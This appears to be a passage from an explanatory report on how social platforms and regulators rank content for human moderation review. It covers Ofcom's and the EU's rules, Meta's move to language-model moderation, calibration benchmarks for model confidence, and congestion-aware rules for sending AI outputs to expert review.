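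Software's growing share of removals doesn't show how much moderators still review. Mezha gave this share as over 85% in August 2025, and Moise gives it as about 97% for January to April 2026. The software may have found more violations, or moderators may have reviewed fewer videos. For example, if the software still removed 85 videos but moderators reviewed so few that their removals fell from 15 to three, the software's share would also rise to about 97%. An outsider would need to know how many videos moderators reviewed, including the ones they left up, to tell which happened.

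## British and European rules on the order of review

TikTok can raise the number of views that triggers a review without telling anyone, and until recently few laws dealt with the order in which platforms review posts. Under Britain's Online Safety Act 2023, the communications regulator Ofcom now recommends that larger and riskier platforms have a policy for deciding what to review first. The European Union's Digital Services Act (DSA) gives some reports priority, limits the use of software to decide complaints, and makes platforms publish error rates, but it doesn't require a general policy for ranking posts for review.

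### Ofcom's three factors

Ofcom announced its codes on illegal content in December 2024. From 17 March 2025, platforms had to take the measures in the codes or use other effective ones, according to Ofcom's *Protecting people from illegal harms online* (2024). A platform that follows the codes counts as complying with the Act, while one that uses other measures must record how it meets the same duties.

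The measure on the order of review, ICU C5, covers services that are large (more than seven million monthly users in the UK) or "multi-risk" (a medium or high risk of at least two kinds of illegal harm). As Ofcom's *Illegal content Codes of Practice for user-to-user services* (2026) sets out, these services should write and apply a policy on which content to review first. The policy should take account of at least three factors:

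- the aim of keeping down the number of UK users who encounter an illegal post
- the severity of the potential harm, including harm to children and whether the post may involve one of the "priority" offences that Parliament listed in the Act
- the likelihood that the post is illegal, including whether a trusted flagger (an organization with a record of accurate reports) has reported it

These are virality, severity and violation probability, the three factors Facebook announced in August 2020. Ofcom's first draft used the word "virality", but the later wording is closer to predicted future views than to how fast a post is spreading now.

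### The evidence for the measure

The factors resemble Facebook's ranking because Ofcom drew on what big platforms already did. In its consultation of November 2023, it supported the measure largely by describing those practices, citing Facebook's and YouTube's own accounts. It reasoned that a platform using these factors would "logically" do less harm than one reviewing complaints in order of arrival, but it gave no measurement of the difference. Little evidence of the difference was available, since Meta's live test of 2021 compared two ranked queues with each other, and LinkedIn's 60% improvement was in speed, not harm.

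Ofcom acknowledged that ranking may leave less popular or less harmful posts up for a long time. It also noted that ranking by virality alone would miss child sexual abuse material, which doesn't usually go viral, as well as threats and intimate images aimed at one person. The charity Refuge had surveyed survivors of domestic abuse and told Ofcom that those who answered had endured online and other technological abuse for at least six months on average.

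Ofcom's evidence that users often misjudge what breaks the rules is weaker than it looks. Ofcom cited Reddit, which acted on 6.27% of the 31.3 million reports it received in 2021. The reports Reddit didn't act on included duplicates and reports of posts it had already dealt with, and many of those reports may have been correct. A platform that assumed only 6.27% of reports were accurate would rank reported posts too low.

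The regulator expected that designing a policy would take a few weeks of staff time and that changing the software would add to the cost. It expected no other large ongoing costs, because ranking changes which posts people review but not necessarily how many.

### What Ofcom leaves to the platforms

Ofcom considered prescribing how platforms should moderate, or what results they should achieve, and rejected both because it lacked the evidence to choose well. A badly chosen target could push platforms toward less effective methods. Ofcom conceded that platforms might give the factors the wrong weight under its more flexible approach. It kept this approach in its final decision in December 2024, saying that no single system would suit such different services.

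Platforms therefore have very wide freedom in choosing the order of review. For the four invented posts from the first section, Meta's Integrity Value gives the order C, D, B, A with no constant and B, D, A, C with a very large one. A platform could defend either order under ICU C5, but if reviewers have time for two posts, the first order leaves 2,400 units of expected harm and the second leaves 25,900.

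ICU C5 also sets no deadline and doesn't require platforms to publish the policy. Under neighboring measures, platforms choose their own targets for speed and accuracy, then provide enough reviewers to meet them. Their staffing must allow for sudden events and the languages their UK users speak. A platform with too few reviewers can therefore set a slow target, although Ofcom could still challenge it under the general duty to remove illegal content swiftly.

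Automatic closing is harder to reconcile with Ofcom's codes. They recommend that a platform review any post it has reason to suspect is illegal, so a low rank should delay the review and not cancel it. But Ofcom doesn't insist on a human reviewer. A platform could argue that its software had already reviewed the post by scoring it, and if scoring counted as review, the recommendation would be much weaker.

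Some critics wanted stricter rules on moderation in general. 5Rights Foundation's *Holes not fixed* objected that the rules require platforms to take down illegal content only where this is technically feasible, and that Ofcom gave too much weight to the cost to business. The first objection matters for the queue because a fast review prevents little harm if the platform can't remove what the reviewer finds.

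### Checking the software's removals first

For known child sexual abuse images, the codes reverse part of the usual ranking. Platforms with a sufficient risk of such images must compare uploads with fingerprints of known images and swiftly remove matches. People then check "an appropriate proportion" of the matches, and Ofcom wants them to start with those most likely to be mistakes. LinkedIn's ranking does the opposite because its reviewers are looking for violations to remove, whereas these reviewers are looking for wrongful removals, as in Meta's HIPO queue.

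Platforms must also record how many false positives these checks find. Because reviewers start with the most doubtful matches, a platform would need a random sample to estimate its overall error rate.

In 2026, Ofcom proposed a similar measure for intimate images shared without consent. Its *Draft amendments to Illegal content Codes of Practice for user-to-user services* lists matters that bear on review, including the severity of the harm and the effect of a wrong decision on the person who posted the image. ICU C5 doesn't mention the second, and its three factors describe only the harm of leaving an illegal post up.

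### Crises and livestreams

The riots after the Southport murders in 2024 led Ofcom to speed up work on measures for emergencies, according to a UK government memorandum. Ofcom's *Draft amendments No. 2 to the Illegal content Codes of Practice* would add a measure on crisis response, and the consolidated draft of June 2026 also includes a dedicated channel for the police. The amendments weren't in force when Ofcom published that draft.

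Ofcom's wider package of proposals could affect the queue more. DIGIT reported that Ofcom wants platforms that offer livestreaming to have moderators available at all times, and wants platforms not to recommend posts that show signs of being illegal until someone or something has reviewed them. The second proposal would make a long wait less dangerous, since fewer people would see a violating post while it waits. But it would also cut the audience of permitted posts, and Post C, for example, has a 95% chance of being harmless. A smaller audience could also lower C's rank, as may have happened to the Urdu newspaper's post, so that C never gets the review that would restore its audience.

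SCL's *Ofcom sets out online safety priorities and roadmap* reported that updated codes, including measures on AI and other automated moderation, were due in autumn 2026. Ofcom's enforcement priorities for the year were hate and terrorist content, harms to women, and child safety, according to MLex's *UK online safety watchdog to prioritize hate content* (2026). These priorities concern types of harm rather than ranking, but an investigation into any of them could examine how a platform orders its reviews.

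### Reports and complaints under the DSA

Article 16 of the DSA requires platforms to let anyone report illegal content, and to decide on these notices in a timely, careful and objective way. Platforms may use software to decide, provided they tell the person who sent the notice that they did so. Article 22 requires platforms to give priority to notices from trusted flaggers, whom national regulators appoint for their expertise, accuracy and independence from the platforms.

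Article 20 of the EU's Digital Services Act covers complaints against platforms' decisions, including a decision to leave up a post after a notice. Qualified staff must supervise the decisions on these complaints, and platforms can't make them by automated means alone. This should stop a platform from letting software close both a notice and the complaint that follows, as Meta's did with the image of the Indian public figure. The duties didn't apply to Facebook until August 2023, after users had reported the Polish post about transgender people in April and May.

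These protections apply to people who use the legal procedure. Someone who reports a post only for breaking a platform's own rules may not get all of them, so the design of the reporting menu matters. In October 2025, the European Commission preliminarily found that Facebook and Instagram lacked simple ways to report illegal content, according to EUbusiness' *Brussels says TikTok and Meta in breach of EU's internet transparency rules* (2025). Slaughter and May's *Commission makes preliminary finding that TikTok and Meta may have breached DSA* notes that the finding also covered how users can challenge moderation decisions.

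The DSA doesn't set a number of reviewers either. Drecksler (2026) calculated in *TikTok reports 189 million monthly users in the EU* that TikTok had 3,738 moderators for the EU in the first half of 2026, 41% fewer than in October 2024. Having people supervise complaints is expensive, and a platform with a shrinking staff may have to move reviewers from other queues to do it.

Platforms must also publish the median time they take to act on notices and to decide complaints. A median can hide long delays for low-ranked notices. If a platform decides 600 of 1,000 notices within an hour and the other 400 after two months, its median is under an hour.

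### Error rates in the common format

The European Commission says platforms' reports should include the accuracy and error rate of their automated moderation. Companies used to present these figures in incompatible ways. A common template now applies, and the largest platforms published their first reports using it in February 2026, according to the European Commission's *Harmonised transparency reports under the DSA bring enhanced clarity on content moderation* (2026). Creatives Unite's *Tech Giants File Transparency Reports Under New DSA Rules* explains that companies must break the data down by type of content, country and month. Snap's *Den Europæiske Union DSA-gennemsigtighedsrapport* (2026), for example, comes with 11 data files, including separate ones for notices, appeals and automated moderation.

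Platforms that report in the same format may still measure accuracy differently. TikTok's accuracy of 97.6% for July to December 2025 is the share of its automated decisions that it confirmed as correct "upon subsequent checks", according to Global Dating Insights. If TikTok checks a random sample of removals, the remaining 2.4% is a fair estimate of the share that were wrong. If it counts as errors only the removals that users successfully appeal, the true error rate is probably higher, because many users never appeal.

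Meta publishes worldwide figures separately from its EU reports, and the error rate they give depends heavily on what the mistakes are divided by. For the third quarter of 2025, Meta reported precision above 90% on Facebook and 87% on Instagram, with at least 36.5 million and 16.2 million wrongful removals respectively, according to Particle.news' *Meta Reports 90%+ Drop in Enforcement Mistakes*. Roughly one removal in ten was therefore a mistake. Meta could also say that it had wrongly removed less than 0.1% of the content on its platforms, because people posted hundreds of billions of items that quarter. If the total was 200 billion, the 52.7 million mistakes were about 0.03% of it. For the next quarter, Meta reported that false positives had more than doubled.

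None of these figures includes missed violations. Suppose 10,000 of a platform's one million posts break its rules, and when the platform removes a permitted post, the user appeals successfully one time in five. The table uses invented numbers to compare two thresholds for automatic action.

| | Lower threshold | Higher threshold |
|---|---|---|
| Posts removed | 5,000 | 1,000 |
| Permitted posts among them | 500 | 10 |
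| Removals reversed on appeal | 100 | 2 |
| Error rate based on appeals | 2% | 0.2% |
| Actual share of removals that were wrong | 10% | 1% |
| Violations missed | 55% | 90% |

Raising the threshold cuts the published error rate to a tenth of what it was, but the platform then misses far more violations. At both thresholds, the published rate understates wrongful removals by a factor of five.

Something similar may have happened at Meta. Particle.news reports that Meta's weekly enforcement mistakes fell by more than 90% after it loosened its moderation in January 2025. The Danish Ministry of Higher Education and Science's *Et glansbillede af gennemsigtighed* cites research by Digitalt Ansvar, which found that Meta cut moderation on Instagram in the EU by 74% during 2025. The two figures cover different areas, but a cut of that size would by itself reduce wrongful removals by 74% if the share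 of mistakes stayed the same.

The EU template also has a field for recall, which does account for missed violations. But if a company calculates recall mostly on posts that reached a reviewer, the figure has the same problem of selective labels.

Users can challenge some missed violations before independent bodies that the DSA created, although the bodies' decisions aren't binding. One of them, Appeals Centre Europe, covers six platforms and accepts disputes about posts left up as well as posts removed, according to its *Transparency Report* (2026). Between April 2025 and March 2026, it overturned 70% of the platform decisions it reviewed that had left reported hate speech up, according to The Register's *EU moderation watchdog says social media giants hate taking down hate speech*. The figure was 83% for TikTok, 74% for Instagram, 61% for Facebook and 58% for YouTube. These percentages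 show that many such mistakes survive the platforms' own procedures, but not how often platforms miss hate speech, because people tend to dispute the decisions they think are clearly wrong.

### Policies, deadlines and privileged reporters

The best argument for a measure like Ofcom's is that a regulator can compare a written policy with a platform's conduct. If a company says it puts threats to life first, Ofcom can ask for records of how long those posts waited for review. The public can't make the same comparison while the policy remains internal. The DSA provides another check by requiring the largest platforms to assess the risks their moderation systems create, undergo independent audits and publish the results.

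Firm priorities are easier to enforce, but they can put less harmful posts ahead of more harmful ones. Suppose a trusted flagger reports post A, and the report makes it certain that A breaks the rules. A's expected harm rises from 900 units to 1,000, still below D's 2,400. Under Ofcom's measure, the report counts as evidence of how likely a violation is, so reviewers with time for two posts can still choose C and D, leaving 2,500 units of expected harm unreviewed. If the platform has to take A first, they review A and C and leave 3,900.

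Giving privileged reporters priority may be worth the delay to other posts when the ranking is wrong. A group that helps victims of image abuse can recognize a serious violation that the software has scored as mild and that few people will see. The delay also depends on how many reports arrive through privileged channels. Meta (2025) counted only 1,965 orders from EU authorities in a report on Facebook, too few to displace much else, but trusted flaggers could send many more.

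Fixed deadlines can displace posts in the same way. The DSA mostly avoids them, but a separate EU regulation gives platforms one hour to remove terrorist content once an authority orders it. That is manageable because the authority has already examined the post. A short deadline for every user report would be much harder to meet, since reviewers would have to work on whichever report was closest to its deadline. More serious reports would wait longer, as they did in Facebook's simulations.

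## Meta's replacement of human reviews by language models, 2025–2026

Neither Ofcom nor the EU requires a person to review every doubtful post, and Meta has been handing much of this work to large language models. These programs, like the ones behind chatbots, can check a post against a written rule. Meta had already cut back its automated filters in January 2025 and begun to leave more of the milder violations to user reports.

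### The cutbacks of January 2025

In December 2024, Meta was removing millions of posts a day. It estimated that one or two in every ten removals were mistakes, not counting its actions against large spam attacks. Meta's *Integrity Reports, First Quarter 2025* (2025) describes the company's response. Its filters would keep looking for illegal content and high-severity violations, but Meta would rely more on user reports before acting on less severe ones. It turned off some automated systems that made too many mistakes, raised the threshold at which others acted automatically, and in some cases required several reviews before a removal. For teenagers, it would still look for and hide milder content such as bullying.

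Before this, a mild violation could enter the review queue through a classifier flag or a user report. Now it often enters only if a user reports it. These reports also get low severity scores, so they are among the most likely to expire after 48 hours without review.

Meta said it had halved its enforcement mistakes in the United States by the end of March 2025. By August, its *Integrity Reports, Second Quarter 2025* (2025) put the reduction at more than 75%. But Meta was also removing much less content. Engadget's *Facebook sees rise in violent content and harassment after policy changes* reports that Facebook acted on 3.4 million hateful posts in the first quarter, its lowest figure since 2018, and that its spam removals fell from 730 million to 366 million.

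The share of removals that are wrong is a better test, since it doesn't fall just because Meta removes less. It was 10% to 20% in December 2024. At the end of June 2026 it was about 9% on Facebook and 8% on Instagram worldwide, according to Meta's *Community Standards Enforcement Report* (2026). That is a much smaller improvement than 75%, though the share may have fallen more in the United States than in other countries.

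### Violent content on Facebook

Meta has repeatedly said that prevalence stayed about the same for most types of violation. Prevalence did rise for violent and graphic content on Facebook, but the increase is easy to miss because each report compares only recent quarters. The table combines figures from four Meta reports, including *Integrity Reports, Third Quarter 2025* (2025).

| Quarter | Share of Facebook views | Meta's explanation for the change |
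|---|---|---|
| October–December 2024 | 0.06–0.07% | |
| January–March 2025 | About 0.09% | More sharing of such content, and work to reduce mistakes |
| July–September 2025 | 0.19–0.20% | Largely new reviewer training and workflows |
| October–December 2025 | 0.15–0.16% | Adjusted detection software |
| April–June 2026 | 0.20–0.21% | Real-world events |

Prevalence roughly tripled in 18 months. Some of that increase may not be real, because Meta measures prevalence from a sample that people label, and better-trained labelers can recognize more violations. But Meta attributed part of the first increase to its efforts to reduce mistakes.

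Prevalence can understate abuse when the rules change. SMEX, a digital rights group, argued that Meta's figures for early 2025 probably didn't reflect what was happening on its platforms, because the January changes also affected how Meta assesses violations such as hate speech. If fewer posts count as violations, prevalence can stay level while users see more abuse.

Outsiders can get around this by applying their own definitions. Ynet's *Meta reduced content moderation and threats of violence, hate speech jumped fourfold* describes a study of comments aimed at US lawmakers. The study found that hateful comments rose from 6,900 to more than 30,000 after the change, and bullying comments from 15,700 to 39,900. These are counts, not shares of all comments, so they would also rise if more people commented on politics. Growth in total comments could explain much of the increase in bullying,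 but it would have to be very large to explain a fourfold rise in hate.

### From clearing the queue to deciding cases

By May 2025, Meta was using language models to take posts out of review queues when it was "highly confident" that they broke no rules. Meta said this left reviewers more time for likely violations and that the models were beginning to outperform people in some policy areas.

On 19 March 2026, Meta (2026) announced a much larger role for AI in content review. Over the next few years, AI would take over work such as repetitive reviews of graphic content and reviews in areas where offenders keep changing tactics, like scams and drug sales. Meta would rely less on outside contractors, which have included Accenture, according to Bloomberg's *Meta to Reduce Role of Outside Content Moderators in Favor of AI* (2026). People would still make the riskiest decisions, such as whether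 to grant appeals against disabled accounts and whether to report something to the police. Meta didn't promise that a person would decide appeals about individual posts.

Language models took over roughly half of all human review requests at Meta in 2025, according to a June 2026 Financial Times report summarized in The Decoder's *Meta employees warn AI moderation rollout is too fast*. The newspaper also reported that Meta planned to raise the share above 90% for some types of content by the end of 2026, and expected the company to save billions of dollars a year. Meta disputed that cost was the reason and said the models performed better.

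The change has good arguments for it besides cost. Human reviewers can only review posts in languages they know. Meta says its new systems work in the languages of 98% of people online, compared with about 80 languages before, and can add capacity in any of them when needed. The systems could also spare people from looking at a lot of disturbing material. But Meta gives no accuracy figures by language, and a system that can process a language may still misjudge its slang or satire.

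### 13% fewer mistakes

As its main evidence, Meta says that on average the models make 13% fewer mistakes than people when enforcing its rules and find 10% more actual violations. Meta did the testing itself and hasn't published the number of posts, the policies and languages involved, or how it chose the posts. It also hasn't said whether a mistake on a post with a million views counts the same as one on a post with ten views.

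To count mistakes, Meta needs a set of decisions that it treats as correct. It says it compares a new system's decisions with those of its "most experienced reviewers", but it hasn't said that the 13% comes from such a comparison. If it does, the experienced reviewers' decisions are probably the standard for both the model and ordinary reviewers. This is a sensible way to catch careless errors, but it would count the model as correct when the model makes the same mistake as the experienced reviewers. For example, Meta's staff defended leaving up the two anti-Muslim images from the British riots, and the Oversight Board overruled them.

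The word "mistakes" is also ambiguous. Suppose human reviewers find 70 of the 100 violations in a test and wrongly remove 20 permitted posts. A model that finds 10% more violations finds 77. If "mistakes" means wrongful removals, a model that makes 13% fewer mistakes makes an average of 17.4 wrongful removals. If it means both missed violations and wrongful removals, the total falls from 50 to 43.5. Of those, 23 are missed violations, which leaves 20.5 wrongful removals, slightly more than the reviewers made. Meta's statements suggest the first meaning but don't confirm it.

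An average can also hide large differences between policies. In March, Meta reported that AI had caught more than twice as much adult sexual solicitation as its reviewers did, with over 60% fewer mistakes. If solicitation made up a tenth of the violations that reviewers found in the later tests, doubling that catch would account for the entire 10% gain, and the models would have found no more violations than people did in all other categories combined.

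It is also unclear which model the averages describe. The Financial Times reported that Meta had used Google's Gemini for moderation and had recently told staff to switch to its own model, Muse Spark. Yet the percentages Meta gave the Guardian in November from its "latest tests" were the same as in June.

Two other results are more informative because they don't depend only on comparing decisions. Meta said its systems helped reduce user reports about the most impersonated celebrities by over 80%. Meta also credits language models with reducing the prevalence of adult nudity and sexual activity on Facebook from 0.10–0.11% of views at the end of 2025 to 0.07–0.08% in the second quarter of 2026. Prevalence includes violations that nobody reported or reviewed, so this decline is the best public evidence that the models reduced harm.

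In March 2026, Meta said that its next reports would reflect the use of AI tools to measure prevalence, so some of the fall in prevalence could come from the change in measurement. If similar models both enforce the rules and label the sample, a violation that they all overlook will stay online and be missing from the prevalence figure.

### What employees and outside groups say

An insider told the Financial Times that the models still removed harmless posts or quietly showed them to fewer people, and that there wasn't enough oversight for such a fast rollout. Other employees made similar complaints to the Guardian in November 2026. *Meta's Content Moderation Said to Be Severely Broken* (Harrison Dupré, 2026) says they described "skeleton teams", some with only two-thirds or half of their former staff. One employee tried to reach teams about a problem and found that the teams no longer existed.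 The employees said that the systems handled nuance badly, particularly in languages other than English, and that even people who knew someone at Meta struggled to get a mistake corrected.

These employees are anonymous and few, and they have seen colleagues lose their jobs. They gave no error rates. But their account doesn't contradict Meta's averages, because the models could make fewer mistakes than reviewers did and still leave more uncorrected. Suppose reviewers used to make 100 mistakes and staff later corrected 30, leaving 70. If the models make 87 and the remaining staff have time to correct only 10, 77 are left.

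Repro Uncensored, a group that tracks online censorship, recorded 210 account takedowns on Meta's platforms in 2025 and 657 in the first half of 2026, about six times as many per month. The increase is hard to interpret because the tally depends on which cases come to the group's attention, so it can rise when the group becomes better known. The totals alone don't show how many of the accounts had broken the rules or whether a language model made the decisions. They are also very small compared with the nearly 53 million posts that Meta estimated it wrongly removed in one quarter of 2025, although losing an account is usually much worse than losing a post.

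Meta replied that the same rules apply to everyone and that claims of enforcement based on political affiliation or advocacy are "baseless". It added that users can appeal. Meta could answer the complaint more fully by publishing how many accounts it disables each month and how many it restores on appeal.

### What is left for people

Previously, a post counted as ambiguous and went to human reviewers if a classifier's score for it fell between two thresholds. A language model can now decide most of those posts first. Reviewers get the posts that the language model also classifies with low confidence, along with the decisions that Meta reserves for people. If the language model classifies a post wrongly but with high confidence, the post no longer counts as ambiguous, even if a person would have recognized the problem immediately.

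A language model's confidence alone is a poor reason to take a post out of the queue. Post C from the first section was very popular and had a 5% chance of being a violation. Suppose a model reads it and is 99% sure that it breaks no rules. If the model is right about the remaining 1% risk, the expected harm is 0.01 × 5 × 100,000, or 5,000 units. That is more than twice the figure for any of the other three posts, so C still belongs first in the queue. D becomes more urgent only if the chance that C is harmless exceeds 99.5%. Meta hasn't said whether the confidence it requires depends on a post's severity and expected views.

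The remaining jobs are also harder, so the need for reviewers falls by less than the number of reviews. If 900 easy jobs take 30 seconds each and 100 difficult ones take three minutes each, people need 12.5 hours to do them all. If models do the easy jobs, they replace 90% of the reviews, but the rest still take people five hours, or 40% of the original time. A company that cut its reviewers by 90% would soon have a backlog of its most difficult cases.

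Reviewers will also seem to get worse. If 90% of jobs are easy, and reviewers are right about 95% of those and 70% of the difficult ones, their overall accuracy is 92.5%. Once the easy jobs are gone, it falls to 70%, even though the reviewers' judgement hasn't changed. A fair comparison between people and models therefore has to use the same posts for both.

According to The Decoder, Meta trains the models on past decisions by human reviewers. As people make fewer decisions, Meta gets fewer new labels, so it has less evidence about new slang or new kinds of scam. The labels it does get come mostly from unusual cases. This makes the selective labels problem worse. The estimates in the bandit ranking that Meta described in 2022 would also become less certain. With a tenth as many reviews of similar posts, the ranking's margin for uncertainty would be more than three times as wide.

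Using the language models' own decisions as labels would make up the shortfall in labels but repeat the models' errors. Older human decisions are also flawed as labels, because reviewers made some of them under rules that Meta has since changed. Meta says it continuously evaluates each model after deployment, but it hasn't said how many new human decisions it collects for this. The most useful new decisions would come from a random sample that includes posts on which the models were highly confident.

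### Whether the models know when they are wrong

Having people review only the posts that models classify with low confidence works only if the models tend to be less confident when they are wrong. *Safety-Flag*, a September 2026 benchmark by Yibo Hu of the Illinois Institute of Technology, tests this on about 1,400 items, half of them harmful, from seven existing datasets. Hu asked six general-purpose language models whether to flag each item and measured their confidence by the probability each model assigned to its own answer.

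The models made very different mistakes. Llama-3.1-8B flagged 85% of the harmless items, while OLMo-2-7B missed 54% of the harmful ones. Hu then calculated how many errors would remain among the automated decisions if people reviewed the lowest-confidence half of the items. The table gives the results for four models.

| Model | Harmless items flagged | Harmful items missed | Wrong decisions overall | Wrong decisions in the most confident half |
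|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-32B | 19% | 9% | 13.6% | 4.4% |
| Gemma-2-9B | 27% | 8% | 17.3% | 8.4% |
| Mistral-7B | 40% | 10% | 25.5% | About 12% |
| OLMo-2-7B | 10% | 54% | 32.2% | 24.7% |

For all six models, this worked better than sending random items to people. But OLMo still misjudged a quarter of the items on which it was most confident. Its average calibration error was almost identical to that of Qwen2.5-32B, the most accurate of the six, so a platform couldn't tell from calibration alone that OLMo misses so much harm.

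People also review half of the items in Hu's test, whereas Meta plans to leave them less than a tenth for some types of content. For Gemma, only an almost perfect ranking could make up the difference. Even if people reviewed 10% of the items and Gemma had judged every one of those wrongly, about 8% of the remaining decisions would still be wrong, roughly the same as in Hu's test.

All six models were overconfident. Temperature scaling corrects this by dividing the log-odds of each answer by a fixed number, 2.7 for OLMo and 9.0 for Llama. After the correction, a score of 99% becomes about 85% for OLMo and 62% for Llama. A platform that replaces one model with another, as Meta reportedly did, therefore can't keep the old thresholds. Even rewording the prompt is risky. When Hu swapped the letters that stood for "flag" and "do not flag", the main direction of error reversed in four of 12 tests.

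The correction also has to fit the posts that the model will judge. If a score of 90% is accurate when half of the posts violate the rules, the same score means only about an 8% chance of a violation in an otherwise similar queue where 1% of posts do. Errors that affect only one language need a more targeted correction, like MCGrad's.

Hu's models are small by current standards and his items are all in English, so his error rates are little guide to Muse Spark's. His testing method still applies, though, and Meta could publish the same table for its own models, along with the share of posts that people review.

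A platform can also check how reliable a language model's confidence is. Bachar, Levi and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Performance Predictors*, trained a second, much simpler model to predict when a language model's decision is wrong. Its inputs include the probability of the chosen answer, the gap between the probabilities of the two likeliest answers, and the confidence level that the language model outputs when prompted for one. The researchers, most of whom work at the company Zefr, tested the method with Gemini, GPT, Llama and Qwen models on two moderation datasets. They report that it achieved a better trade-off between accuracy and cost than any single measure of uncertainty. On one dataset, which had 1,500 items, the language models' decisions were correct about 80% to 90% of the time.

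The researchers also asked the language models to reason step by step before answering. This made the models more confident but less well calibrated, so they left the signals from that reasoning out of their reported results. A long explanation from a model is therefore not a good reason to skip a human review.

The system compares the second model's estimate with a threshold that depends on the costs of mistakes and reviews. Bachar and colleagues assumed that a review costs 64% as much as a mistake, based on reviewers' pay and the business lost when errors drive customers away. If each caught mistake counts once, a review that always gives the right answer is worthwhile only when the language model is more than 64% likely to be wrong. (Their formula effectively counts each one twice, which lowers the figure to 32%.) Few posts would qualify. But a missed threat of violence might reasonably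 count for 100 times the cost of a review, in which case a 1% chance of error would justify one.

Their language models could also give two kinds of "inconclusive" answer. One means that there isn't enough evidence, as with an unclear image, and sends the post to a senior reviewer. The other means that the policy doesn't cover the case, and prompts the company to clarify its rules or retrain the model. The second kind could have helped the Urdu newspaper, whose post two reviewers removed under unclear guidance. But it works only if the model detects that the guidance is unclear. The two reviewers didn't notice, and a model trained on decisions like theirs may also fail to detect this.

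## Ordering expert review of AI outputs

Meta increasingly leaves its human reviewers the cases that its models can't settle. Other organizations similarly have to decide which AI outputs their experts should read first. A hospital may use a chatbot to draft replies to patients, a software company may generate code faster than its senior engineers can read it, and an AI developer may have more training examples in chemistry than its chemists can check. Social media rankings are a useful starting point for these decisions, but parts of them work poorly for AI outputs.

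### From posts to answers, code and training examples

| Factor | For a post | For an AI output |
|---|---|---|
| Severity | Harm of the violation if it is real | Cost of an error that nobody detects |
| Violation probability | Chance that the post breaks the rules | Chance that the output is wrong |
| Virality | Predicted further views | People, decisions or training examples that the output will affect |

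Multiplying the three factors gives the expected harm, as it does for posts. Suppose a chatbot writes two pieces of advice about a drug. A reply to one patient has a 20% chance of being wrong, and a leaflet for 2,000 patients has a 1% chance. The expected number of people misled is 0.2 for the reply and 20 for the leaflet. If an error would be equally dangerous to every reader, a pharmacist should read the leaflet first, even though the reply is more likely to be wrong.

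Review time matters more for AI outputs than for posts, because checking a date takes a minute and checking a mathematical proof can take days. So it makes sense to divide expected harm by review time, as Facebook's simulator did.

The reach of an AI output is often unknown. A platform counts every view of a post, but a company may not know how many programmers have copied a piece of code into other projects. It is also hard to predict how much one wrong training example among a million will change a model's behavior.

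AI systems also repeat their mistakes. A model that gets the interaction between two drugs wrong may give the same wrong advice in thousands of answers, worded so differently that software wouldn't recognize them as copies. An expert who finds the mistake in an answer that only one person read can help the developer correct it everywhere, but a ranking that counts only the readers of each answer would put that answer near the bottom.

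Meta could at least assign a severity score to each type of violation in its own rules. Some fields have scales for their own errors, such as security flaws in software, but there is no agreed way to compare the severity of a security flaw with that of a wrong dose or an invented legal case. An organization that has to rank all three could try several plausible scales and review first the outputs that score near the top on all of them.

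Timing is different too. A platform can take down a post while it is still spreading, or wait to see whether it spreads. But a patient may act on a chatbot's answer within a minute, so protecting that patient usually requires reviewing the answer before it is sent.

### Sending an output to review only when it is worth the delay

The two fixed thresholds in the first section do not adjust for how busy reviewers are. Lykouris and Weng propose a rule that accounts for reviewers' workload. They developed it for content moderation but argue it could help wherever a limited number of people check automated decisions.

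In their model, software first makes a provisional decision to keep or remove an item, which stands unless a person reverses it. The software then decides whether to add the item to the review queue. The only information it has about an item is its type. With more data, it can learn how often items of that type are harmful, but only a human review can show whether a particular item is.

In this example with invented numbers, an AI system proposes changes to a company's code, and each change would stay in use for 100 days. One in ten changes to payment code contains a bug that loses the company 50 units a day, while a sound change is worth 2 units a day. Without review, accepting a payment change loses an average of 5 units a day, and rejecting it loses an average of 1.8. The software should therefore reject the change, at an expected loss of 180 units over 100 days.

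Half of the layout changes contain a bug, but a bug loses only 1 unit a day and a sound change gains 1. Either decision therefore loses an average of 0.5 units a day, or 50 over 100 days. Reviewing the payment change is worth more than three times as much as reviewing the layout change, but a rule that sends the closest calls to an expert would choose the layout change, because its two decisions are equally good.

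The rule for admitting an item to the queue compares this loss with the number of items already waiting. The software admits the item if:

β × expected loss without a review ≥ number of items of the same type already waiting

The number waiting roughly measures how much one more review would delay the others. Lykouris and Weng multiply the number of types by the longest time that any item stays in use, and set β to 1 divided by the square root of the product. With two types and 100 days, β is about 0.07. The payment change then scores 12.7 and the layout change 3.5, so the software admits a payment change if no more than 12 are waiting and a layout change if no more than three are. On a quiet day an expert reviews both types, but when many changes arrive, the software decides more of them alone.

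When a reviewer becomes free, the software picks the type with the longest queue, adjusted for how quickly people can review that type, and takes its oldest item. Harm affects this choice through the admission rule, which allows longer queues for types with larger losses, so reviewers usually turn to those types first.

### Why fixed thresholds fall short

Lykouris and Weng show what can happen when a system ignores congestion, using a simple example in which one item arrives in each period and a review takes two periods on average. Suppose that each item stays in use for 100 periods and the software sends every item to review in order of arrival. The backlog grows by about one item every two periods. By period 100, a new item has about 50 others ahead of it and waits about 100 periods, by which time it is no longer in use. From then on, the reviewer works constantly but prevents almost no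 harm. If the software sends no items to review, the reviewer has nothing to do. A fixed threshold can lead to either result, depending on how many items qualify.

Lykouris and Weng compare each rule with an idealized benchmark that has the same number of reviewers but no waiting times. Under the two extreme policies, the gap from this benchmark can grow in proportion to the longest time an item stays in use, while under the congestion-aware rule it grows at most with the square root of that time. The difference matters for code that may run for years. If items stay in use 100 times as long, the limit on the gap rises tenfold under the congestion-aware rule instead of a hundredfold.

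Another simulation covered 500,000 periods with a changing number of reviewers. Nine reviewers worked for 4,000 periods, then two for 1,000, and the cycle repeated. At the chosen rates, the reviewers could complete about 1,900 reviews per cycle, while about 3,000 posts arrived. Around 1,000 of these posts were of a usually harmless type, and 2,000 were of a borderline type.

Sending every borderline post to review creates 2,000 jobs, so the backlog grows by about 100 per cycle. Sending only the usually harmless type creates 1,000 jobs and leaves nearly half of the review capacity unused. Lykouris and Weng tested both of these rules, the two extreme policies, and a more flexible rule that adjusted to the expected numbers of posts and reviewers but not to the actual queue.

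Lykouris and Weng raised the posts' lifetime from 50 to 500 periods. The losses of the five alternative rules relative to the benchmark generally grew in proportion to the lifetime. At 500 periods, the congestion-aware rule remained close to the benchmark, while all five alternatives did much worse.

Coming close to the benchmark is less impressive than it may sound, because the benchmark leaves more than a third of posts unreviewed and can't save a post for a later period when more reviewers are working. The simulation also gave the software the true distribution of harm for each type, which an organization starting to use a new AI system wouldn't have.

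### Reviews that improve later decisions

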